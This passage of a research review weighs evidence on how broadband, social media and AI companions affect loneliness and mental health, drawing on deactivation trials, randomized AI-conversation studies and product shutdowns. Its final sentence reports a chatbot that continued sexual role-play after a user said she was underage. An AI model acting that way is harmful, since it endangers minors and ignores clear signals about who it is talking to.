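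Both studies also use data for large areas. Spain has only 50 provinces, and hospital records don't show whether a girl had fibre at home. If hospitals in the provinces that got fibre early also became quicker to diagnose depression, diagnoses there would rise even if no more girls were depressed. The increase in deaths makes it less likely that quicker diagnosis explains the whole result, but in 69 percent of the combinations of province and year, no one aged 15 to 19 died this way, so the estimates for deaths are fragile. American states are larger still, and state averages combine cities with fast connections and villages without them. Anything else that changed faster in well-connected states, such as how schools dealt with mental health, could be mistaken for an effect of broadband.

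Dante Donati and colleagues compared Italian towns that got broadband earlier or later depending on their distance from old telephone switching stations, according to a summary from Columbia Business School. People born between 1985 and 1995 were over 20 percent more likely to go into hospital with a mental health problem in a given year if their town had full broadband access than if it had none. Among people born between 1974 and 1984, who were already adults when broadband arrived, there was no meaningful change. Admissions are rare, so a 20 percent rise affects few people. Still, this is stronger evidence than the comparisons between provinces or states.

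Broadband may have prevented some deaths among adults. In *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, Johnson and Persico estimate that a 10 percent increase in the share of an American county's residents with access reduced suicides by about 1 percent, mostly among people aged 25 to 64. They think this happened because poverty and unemployment also fell in those counties. Teenagers with the same access have less to gain from new local jobs. The harm to teenagers also fits the results from 3G coverage, which weakened students' sense of belonging at school.

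### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using one service and compare them with users who continue. They can't randomly take broadband away from a province in the same way. In a 2020 study, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

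Allcott and a larger team reported two much bigger trials in 2025, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Six weeks without Facebook before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, compared with one week without it. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD. People over 35 seemed to account for most of the benefit of leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, although the researchers treat these patterns as exploratory.

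These effects are small, and some of the improvement may not come from leaving the service, because participants know they have stopped using it and may report what they think the researchers hope to hear. The 2020 trial also left out anyone who wanted more than $102 to give up Facebook for a month, so it can't show how leaving affects the people who value it most. And because participants filled some of the time with television, the trial partly compares Facebook with television. Chadi and Hoffmann suggest that this may be one reason the results are unfavorable to social media.

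The 0.09 SD effect in the 2020 trial is close to the 0.085 SD effect in the college study, but the trial took Facebook away from individuals whose friends kept it, while the college study measured its arrival on a whole campus. Someone who leaves alone no longer sees her classmates' posts, but her classmates still arrange their parties on Facebook.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, describe a 2023 study of American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on their campus would leave too, they were instead willing to pay an average of $28 for themselves and the others to give up TikTok, and $10 to give up Instagram.

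Together, these answers show what it costs to be the one person who stays off. Take a campus where nobody uses Instagram as the starting point and give it a value of zero. Using Instagram along with everyone else is then worth −$10. Leaving alone is worse by another $47:

value of being the only one off = −10 − 47 = −$57

The same calculation for TikTok gives −28 − 59 = −$87. So the average student is better off joining once the others have, even though she would prefer that nobody had joined. Bursztyn's team calls this a collective trap. In their study, 58 percent of students said they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 57 percent a world without TikTok.

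The deactivation experiments don't fit this account perfectly. If leaving while others stay were so bad for people, those whom Allcott's teams paid to leave should have felt worse, but they felt slightly better. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will miss an app. They may also value things that a mood questionnaire doesn't cover, such as hearing about a party in time to go.

Haidt and Rausch campaign for stricter limits on teenagers' use of social media and describe their essay as the case for the prosecution, but one of their surveys is useful here because it asked about several kinds of product. Among Americans aged 18 to 27, 47 percent wished TikTok had never existed and 34 percent said the same of Instagram, compared with 19 percent for messaging apps and 17 percent for Netflix. People can enjoy or quit Netflix regardless of what their friends do. But messaging apps depend on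 friends as much as Instagram does, so needing other people on a service isn't enough to make users resent it.

### Which causes an AI companion shares

In the Facebook study, the cause of harm with the best evidence was social comparison, which an AI companion mostly doesn't prompt. It doesn't show users edited highlights of their classmates' lives, so it gives them little to feel inferior to. If comparison caused most of Facebook's harm, an hour with a companion should damage mood less than an hour on a social network. Users might still compare their partners with the companion. A woman might come to find her boyfriend impatient next to a chatbot that never gets tired, which would threaten the relationship more than her opinion of herself.

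Companions also give users little reason for fear of missing out, the worry that friends are having fun without you, because a user's friends don't interact with each other on a companion app. Companies can imitate the feeling by sending messages in which a character asks where the user has been, but she can ignore them without missing anything her friends will talk about the next day.

AI companions can harm mental health through lost sleep, just as earlier media did, because a chatbot will answer for as long as the user keeps typing. Teenagers with a phone in the bedroom are the most exposed, and the Spanish and American studies both found some loss of sleep at that age. A trial that measures only loneliness could miss this harm, or even count late-night conversations as a benefit if they make users less lonely.

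Whether AI companions reduce the time people spend with others depends on what they displace. In Spain, girls with faster internet reported less time with family and friends, and in one trial a two-week break from AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness. In West Germany, however, RTLplus viewers mainly gave up housework and seem to have had nicer evenings. An adult who talks to a companion instead of doing housework may benefit in the same way.

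A companion should also be a much weaker trap than Instagram, because it is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have one. The main risk is that a user's friends stay home with their own companions instead of seeing her. Bursztyn's two questions would help to measure this. Researchers could ask companion users how much they would want to be paid to stop for a month, and then how much if most of their friends stopped too. If the second amount is far lower, their friends' use of companions is probably leaving them with less company.

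## What happens when people start or stop talking to AI

If an AI companion takes over part of what friends do, people who start talking to one should see less of others, and people who stop should see more of them. Two trials in 2026 each tested one half of that prediction, and both found effects in the predicted direction. However, several smaller studies found that chatbots relieve loneliness or make no difference to it.

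### A month of personal conversations

In the largest trial, a French study reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, using any tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

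*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the research plan published before the trial began, sets out two pairs of rival hypotheses. Daily conversations with AI might help people put their worries into words and feel better, or might keep them dwelling on those worries. People who coped better might then see their friends more (AI as a complement to company), or they might find AI easier and see their friends less (AI as a substitute). The plan also suggests that an AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel could make the user less willing to make up.

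The plan allowed for every outcome, so no result could prove it wrong, but it fixed the measures in advance, which kept the researchers from choosing the ones with the worst results. Participants rated their loneliness, life satisfaction and mood. They also reported how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household.

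The results favoured the pessimistic hypothesis in each pair. People in the AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so people's enjoyment of a chatbot is a poor indicator of whether it is good for them.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in a trial this large a significant effect can be very small. For two equal groups measured once, a rough rule is

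smallest effect a trial can reliably detect = 5.6 ÷ √(number of people)

in standard deviations. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, which gives 0.06 SD. If all 12,365 finished, a difference of only 0.035 SD would be statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that a month of such conversations doesn't cure loneliness in the general population, but the abstract alone doesn't show that it does much harm.

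These are also access effects, so they are probably smaller than the effect on people who changed their habits. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), shows that the comparison group could keep using AI, even for personal matters, so the trial compares more AI conversation with less.

### How a short chat could cost a dinner

The plan called for "brief" conversations. If each took five minutes, a participant spent about two hours and twenty minutes on them over the month. That is too little time to replace many dinners, so lost time can't be the main explanation.

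The chatbot might instead have weakened people's urge to seek company without satisfying their need for it. Someone who has already talked through her day with a chatbot has less reason to ring a friend and suggest eating together. The results fit this explanation better than one in which the chatbot also met her need for company, because then she shouldn't have felt lonelier.

Louis Fréget suggested another explanation to Osmonbekov, that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. Low mood would then come before eating dinner alone. The trial can't show which came first, because it measured both in the same survey at the end of the month.

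The study also can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of thinking about oneself every day. A comparison group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped, because if that group had also become lonelier, the AI would not be the cause. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't check whether people who complained to the chatbot fared worse than people who made plans with it.

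### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested the other half of the prediction in a deactivation experiment between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About half had to stop using AI for 14 days, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

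| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Time spent socialising, average over the period | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
| Time spent socialising, growth in the gap per day | +0.024 SD | below 0.001 |
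| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |

The average difference in time spent socialising missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while its growth easily passed it. These results are compatible if the gap started near zero, because averaging the early days with the late ones hides much of the change. A gap that averages 0.13 SD over 14 days and grows by 0.024 SD a day begins at about −0.03 and ends at about 0.29. A gradual rise is plausible, since someone who gives up AI on Monday may take a week to arrange lunch with a friend. But it would be a mistake to extend the trend and predict a much larger gap after two months.

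In their written answers, about 42 percent of participants described better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, as functional similarity predicts. But only 7.7 percent of answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, while 18.8 percent described seeking out more contact in general.

The trial also provides some evidence against the more hopeful idea that AI saves people time, which they then spend with friends. If that were happening, people without AI should have seen others less. Instead, they saw others more often, and they didn't work significantly longer.

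Most of these participants weren't using AI as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The trial therefore tests whether AI displaces the small conversations people have when they ask each other for help. It provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night, who might miss it more or regain more human contact without it.

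### How firm the deactivation result is

About 86 percent of the group that stopped for two weeks finished the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, perhaps because the longer break came with an $80 bonus and the shorter one with less than $6. If busy, sociable people in the one-day group dropped out because the surveys weren't worth their time, those who remained would look lonelier than the original group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the answers to account for dropout, but reweighting only corrects for differences that the baseline survey measured.

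They had also planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found on loneliness. Repeated surveys made the trial more precise than planned, but the estimate may well still be too high, as with the small Indian study of cable television.

Oddly, the stopping group was still less lonely two weeks after participants could use AI again. The estimated difference was larger than before, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up. The stopping group said they were using AI less than the others, but account records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. Perhaps people had revived friendships while off AI and kept them up afterward.

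As in the Facebook deactivation trials, participants' expectations could explain part of the results. If people had heard that AI makes users lonely, those expectations would produce the pattern the two AI trials found. Two details suggest that expectations don't explain everything. People who gave up AI reported no significant improvement in their emotional state or general well-being, which they presumably would have if they were trying to please the researchers. And the French participants counted dinners, which leaves less room for interpretation than a question about feelings.

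Together, the trials are decent evidence that AI conversation displaces some human contact. They used opposite interventions in different countries, and one mostly changed personal use while the other mostly changed work use, yet contact with people moved in the predicted direction in both. The best available estimate of the effect is 0.10 SD, from the American trial, which is small and may be too high.

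### Studies that found relief, or nothing

The best-known evidence in favour of companions is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes how the researchers varied the chatbot's behaviour. A useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. After 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic one, people felt significantly less lonely, and the drop was about as large as after talking to a person. In a further study, people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week, and the relief recurred.

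Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a two-week experiment with students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a supportive chatbot, some texted another student chosen at random, and some wrote a one-sentence journal. The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end.

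Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, measured on a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others.

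*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth experiment, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the AI's voice was, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

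| Experiment | What people did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversation, 28 days | Carrying on as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI assistants, 14 days | One day without them | Fell |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day with a friendly chatbot, 7 days | Their own loneliness before each conversation | Fell after conversations |
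| UBC News | Texting a supportive chatbot, two weeks | Texting a student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell only with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika for 10 minutes a day, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day, 28 days | Other voices and topics | No significant difference in the revised analysis |

Few of these results actually contradict each other, because the studies asked different questions.

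### Relief that wears off

A chatbot can relieve loneliness after every conversation and still leave a person lonelier over the month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loneliness has an SD of 10 points and that each conversation lowers it by 3 points for one hour. Suppose also that the user gradually sees less of her friends, which raises her loneliness by 1 point all day long. Over 16 waking hours,

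average change = 1 − (3 × 1/16) = about +0.8 points

A study that questions her just before and after each conversation correctly finds a fall of 3 points every day, while one that compares her with non-users at the end of the month correctly finds a rise of nearly 1 point, or 0.08 SD.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version of the work by De Freitas's team, concerns short-term changes. The student experiment is more informative because it looked at both short-term and lasting changes in the same people. Their mood improved after chatting, but there was no lasting fall in loneliness.

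Momentary relief still has value. Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may badly need an hour of feeling less alone, even if a monthly average would barely reflect it. But that relief also gives her a reason to come back the next evening, whether or not she is becoming less lonely overall. Researchers can't tell from before-and-after ratings whether the companion is helping her recover or she merely keeps returning to it.

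### The alternative to a chatbot

Whether a chatbot seems to help also depends on what the comparison group does. Li compared the chatbot with a very strong alternative, a fellow student who texted every day for two weeks and might become a friend. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students more often returned support when talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else, which a chatbot doesn't let them do.

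That comparison is useful to a university deciding whether to buy a chatbot or pair up its first-year students, but less useful for someone who has nobody to text. The journal is a closer comparison for that person, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did.

Word games are another sensible comparison because they also take ten minutes of typing. After one and two weeks, people who used Replika reported wanting company or support more than the word-game players did, but the difference was gone by the third week. The app may have reminded them of what they were missing, or made them more eager to see people. Neither activity measurably changed their social health.

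The null result from that experiment is only weak evidence that there was no effect. By the rule given earlier, with 155 people finishing, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or larger, so it would usually have missed an effect like the one in the deactivation trial. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD in a single comparison takes about 3,100 people, so most small trials of companions will find "no effect" whether or not there is one.

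### Voice, minutes and a statistical trap

In the March 2025 version of their study, Fang and colleagues reported that people who talked to ChatGPT by voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, at least at low levels of use. They also reported that people who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. Both findings spread widely, but neither shows how voice or time spent using ChatGPT affects people.

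The voice result comes from comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice itself affected time, so adjusting for time undoes part of the random assignment. Participants spent 4.4 minutes a day typing, against 5.6 with a neutral voice and 6.2 with an expressive one. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore unusually keen, while six minutes was typical for someone using voice. If keen users tend to be lonelier anyway, voice will look beneficial even if it does nothing.

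A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of voice or topic. It still found that people who used the chatbot more did worse, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. To test whether longer use makes people worse off, a study would need to assign some people to, say, five minutes a day and others to an hour.

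The experiment also had no group without AI. Across all its groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, which might be due to the chatbot or the holidays. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined completed the experiment, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

In the deactivation trial, how many minutes a day people had been using AI made no difference to how much stopping helped them, but those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. The early internet studies would suggest the opposite, because the harm to beginners faded as they gained experience. The trial's result fits a slower kind of displacement, in which people gradually stop asking colleagues for help until asking feels strange. But the trial didn't assign starting dates, and people who signed up early differ from later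 users in many other ways.

### Using AI by choice

Most of these experiments told people to use a chatbot, but people choose to use AI companions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that choice matters. In two of its experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute typed conversation.

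People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no better than people rated human partners, although they were somewhat more satisfied. Another language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

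This could explain why some trials find that assigned conversations do no good. A French adult who would never have confided in a chatbot may find the daily task tiresome, while someone who seeks out a companion gets more from it. But reluctance can't explain the American trial, whose participants had chosen to use AI and still grew less lonely when they stopped.

Neither trial covers people who chose an AI for company and then had it taken away at random, though this case matters most for AI companions. They could react differently from both groups. Someone who talks mostly to her companion might be lonelier for weeks after losing it, until she finds other company, if she finds any.

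People's choice between an AI and a human also changes with experience. After the five-minute conversations, 70 percent of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared even among people who had first asked for a human. Part of the reason was that people who had wanted a human partner and got one received less emotional support than they had expected.

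Shi and colleagues used the same 28-day OpenAI trial that produced the findings on voice to check whether the shift lasts. Daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal. This matters for forecasting because the shift may reach people who didn't go to AI for company. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and ends up mentioning her divorce may be more willing to start with the chatbot next time.

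However, people's behavior differs from their stated preferences. Li's students kept texting each other more often than they kept texting the chatbot. Two weeks may give a human partner time to become interesting that five minutes with a stranger doesn't.

### Who had company to lose

Participants also differed in how much human contact AI could displace. First-year students live among hundreds of possible friends. Users in the deactivation trial could turn to relatives and colleagues when the chatbot was blocked. In the OpenAI trial, participants were 40 on average, and 72 percent had never used a companion app.

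The displacement account predicts that isolated people should gain the most from a chatbot, or at least lose the least, because they have little company to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Her article describes no comparison group, though, and people who join such a programme when they are at their loneliest often improve anyway. The French plan included comparing people who began the trial more lonely with those who began it less lonely, which is the right test of the prediction and has enough participants to be informative.

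The average effect in the general population poorly predicts the effect on a housebound widower, which would itself poorly predict the effect on a 19-year-old in a university residence.

### A year with a companion

None of the experiments lasted longer than about a month, apart from follow-ups. Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, cover longer periods but lack random assignment.

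In the year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, the links between heavy use, less time with people and lower well-being were weak. Users who were one SD heavier in their use at the end of the year spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 = about −0.02 SD

of well-being associated with lost company. How heavily people had used companions at the start didn't directly predict their well-being a year later.

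Most people who dropped out had left the recruitment website, but heavy users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the results would still exclude users who became absorbed in their companions and stopped answering surveys, and users who made friends and lost interest in both the companion and the surveys.

A 2026 study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in *Psychological Science* addressed a weakness of most such research by testing both whether AI companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later AI companionship. It linked turning to AI for company with greater loneliness. Testing both directions improves on a single survey because it can show whether lonely people are more likely to turn to AI. Like the year-long panel, though, the study can't rule out that events between surveys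 changed both loneliness and AI use.

An earlier study of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 by some of the researchers who ran the year-long panel, found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship. It compared users at one point in time, so it can't show whether the lower well-being or the companionship use came first.

This observational work points in the same direction as the two large trials, which makes it somewhat more credible. But it doesn't add much independent support, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions. It also can't show whether the effects found in a month grow over a year or fade as users learn what a companion is good for.

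### The friends who weren't in the trial

Every experiment here changed the habits of scattered individuals and asked only them how they felt. If a participant in the French trial skipped dinner with her brother, he may have eaten alone too, but the trial had only about 12,000 participants in the whole country, so he was almost certainly not among those asked.

The trial that took AI away has the same omission. If a woman can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe and rings her mother instead, both have one more conversation that day, but the trial records only the daughter's.

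## Measuring AI companions through bans, age limits and product changes

Comparing whole places, as Olken did with Javanese villages, would also capture effects on users' friends and families, but it requires similar places with and without AI companions. These are hard to find because chatbots reached most of the world at once. Most sudden changes in access since then have been losses, as when a government banned a chatbot, a company barred teenagers or a developer retired a model.

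### What could replace the old designs

Terrain cannot isolate the effect of AI companions as it can for television. A mountain that spoils television reception rarely stops a phone from sending a few lines of text. Where the signal is too weak even for text, people also lack video, maps and social networks, so comparing them with people who have a signal would measure the effect of the whole mobile internet. Comparisons at the edges of phone and broadband networks have the same problem.

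Staggered entry still happens on a smaller scale. Companies can launch a feature in one country or language before another, sign up schools at different times, or give free subscriptions to some customers first. For example, Meta planned to let parents block its AI characters from early 2026, starting in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Until the feature reached New Zealand, teenagers there would have been a reasonable comparison group for those in Australia.

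Companies also restrict access in some places but not others. Do and colleagues mention that Chai, a companion app, blocked free use in particular countries, and that users learned of this only when they hit the limit. The surprise helps researchers because users could not adjust beforehand. But a company might well choose countries where it earns little from free users, and those countries may differ in other ways.

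Differences between American states' laws may also allow comparisons. State legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Researchers could compare people on either side of a state border if the laws change how much people use companions, though a law that only requires a warning probably won't change that.

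| Older design | Nearest equivalent for AI companions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Matched towns | Schools or universities with and without a free subscription | Students without one can use other chatbots |
| Stations opening on different dates | Releases by country or language, state laws | Few places, short delays |
| Signals behind hills | None | Weak signals block the whole internet |
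| Edges of a network | Age limits | False ages, and friends on both sides of the line |
| No close equivalent | Bans, shutdowns and retired models | Losing a companion differs from never having had one |

An age limit, like the edge of a network's coverage, gives similar people different access. Someone who turned 18 last week is almost the same as someone who will turn 18 next week, but only the first may use an adults-only app. Researchers can plot loneliness against age and look for a jump at 18, a method called regression discontinuity. The method requires that nothing else relevant change at that birthday, which is doubtful because many people can also vote, buy alcohol or sign a lease at 18. Even if it works, it estimates the effect only for people of about that age.

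### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then allowed it back in late April. Two teams of economists and business researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. They found no overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' output, but less experienced programmers became more productive. The share of them who produced anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent.

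Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent, and that beginners' productivity depended on it most. The two studies of the same ban therefore reach opposite conclusions about beginners.

Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. That is plausible, but the teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. In both studies only Italy had the ban, so something else that happened there that spring could explain the results. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the week before the ban and the week before Easter 2022 and found little, which makes a coincidence less likely in their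 case.

Many Italians quickly found ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy compared with the rest of the European Union. The increase faded over the next three days, which is consistent with people having found what they needed. Over the week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9 percent higher than expected. Bonabi's team argues that such workarounds barely affected its results, but they mean we can't assume that every Italian lost access.

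Both teams could begin their studies after the ban because GitHub automatically records what programmers do and when. Nobody keeps a similar record of dinners with friends, so if a government banned AI companions, researchers who hadn't already surveyed people would have to rely on what people remembered or had posted online.

### People who take up a companion

Online posts at least let researchers look back at what people wrote before they took up a companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They took each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting date and collected everything the person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

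The researchers compared Replika users with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who hadn't posted about AI assistants at all. To make the groups more alike, they compared people with similar propensity scores, which estimate from a person's earlier behaviour how likely that person was to join the Replika group. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups' posts changed after the starting date. Replika users wrote more about other people, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

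Each user chose when to start, so an event such as a divorce could have led someone both to download Replika and to write about being lonely. Matching on the previous year's posts can't rule that out. The first post may also come months after someone starts using Replika, and joining a forum where people discuss loneliness could change what they write about even if they feel the same. These problems make the study weaker evidence than the French and American trials.

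### Losing a companion

Users don't choose the date when a company changes or withdraws a companion. Do and colleagues found 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 cases a whole service, a character or a model disappeared. Most of the others limited how much people could talk to the companion or what they could talk about. Safety or regulation played a part in 15 cases, and commercial or organisational trouble in 11. These reasons matter for research because they had little to do with how lonely individual users were at the time.

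The 30 events differ widely, as three examples show. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning but kept the companion itself. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, brought it back after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 but let adults continue.

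Do's team had enough data on 19 disruptions to analyse what people wrote in the platforms' Reddit forums, about 7.1 million posts and comments. They used the 90 days before each event to predict what would have happened without it, and compared the prediction with what happened in the next 14 days. They also used three other forums, on films, mental health and Alexa, to allow for changes in mood unrelated to companions.

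On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent at the time of the disruption, the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5 percent, and the odds of stress by 5.8 percent. For something rare, a rise in the odds is nearly the same as a rise in the share of posts. Loneliness did not clearly rise on average, but it rose more when a disruption cut off a way of relating to the companion, and when the company offered no help such as a way to save old conversations.

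Someone who has just lost a companion differs from someone who never had one, so these users' grief doesn't show that companions had been keeping them well. When the companion app Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users whom the researcher Jaime Banks questioned described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that people who ended the relationship themselves had more closure, while those who thought the change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it.

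What a study finds therefore depends on when it measures people:

change since the loss = grief that remains − the part of the companion's effect that has worn off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion has made a man 2 points lonelier than he would otherwise be, because he sees less of his friends. Then the company shuts it down. A week later, grief has added 4 points and he hasn't yet called anyone, so he is 4 points lonelier than before the shutdown. This makes it look as if the companion had been protecting him. Six months later, he has stopped grieving and sees his friends again, so he is 2 points less lonely than before the shutdown. Only the second measurement is a correct estimate of the companion's effect.

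The 14 days after a disruption are mostly too early for that second measurement. In the Reddit data, a lack of support was initially linked to 49 percent higher odds of loneliness, and this odds ratio fell by about 3.8 percent a day. At that rate, the difference would disappear in about 10 days (0.400 ÷ 0.0384 in log odds). Short-lived distress would produce this pattern, but so would the most upset users giving up and leaving the forum.

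These results don't contradict the American deactivation trial, whose participants mostly used AI for work and knew they would get it back. Still, the distress is a harm of withdrawing a companion, whether the companion had helped or harmed its users.

### Why Reddit posts are a weak measure

A forum's overall mood can change without any change in how its members feel. For example, a forum might have 1,000 posts a day, 50 of which express loneliness. If the company removes a popular character and users stop writing 400 cheerful posts a day about funny conversations, the same 50 lonely posts rise from 5 percent of the total to 8.3 percent. The odds that a post expresses loneliness rise by 73 percent, even though nobody is lonelier.

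A few people can also write many of the posts that researchers study. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X, from only 381 accounts, protesting against the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief to win back the model, which OpenAI did restore within days.

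The software that labels posts also makes mistakes. The loneliness classifier that Do's team used was right about 90 percent of the time in earlier tests. If 50 of every 1,000 posts expressed loneliness, and the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds of post, it would correctly flag 45 posts and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of the posts it labeled lonely would be errors. These errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stayed constant, but posts about missing a chatbot may confuse a classifier trained on posts about missing people.

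The choice of events adds another bias. Unless users lost access completely, Do's team included a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. This makes sense for a list of disruptions, but it makes the average a poor guide to the effects of the many updates that nobody complained about. Do and colleagues rightly describe their results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' mental health.

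### Teenagers after the Character.AI restriction

Character.AI's restriction could support a better study design because it applied only to users under 18. The company announced it on October 29, 2025, and set a deadline of November 25 to put it into effect. In the meantime, Nolan reports, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that gradually. Researchers could compare changes in the social lives of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds who were using the app before the announcement.

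No quantitative study of this kind seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Qualitative evidence suggests the restriction had mixed effects. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users accept the case for protecting teenagers from sexual content but object to losing comfort and creative play as well. By contrast, one account describes a chatbot that continued with sexual role-play after the user said she was underage.

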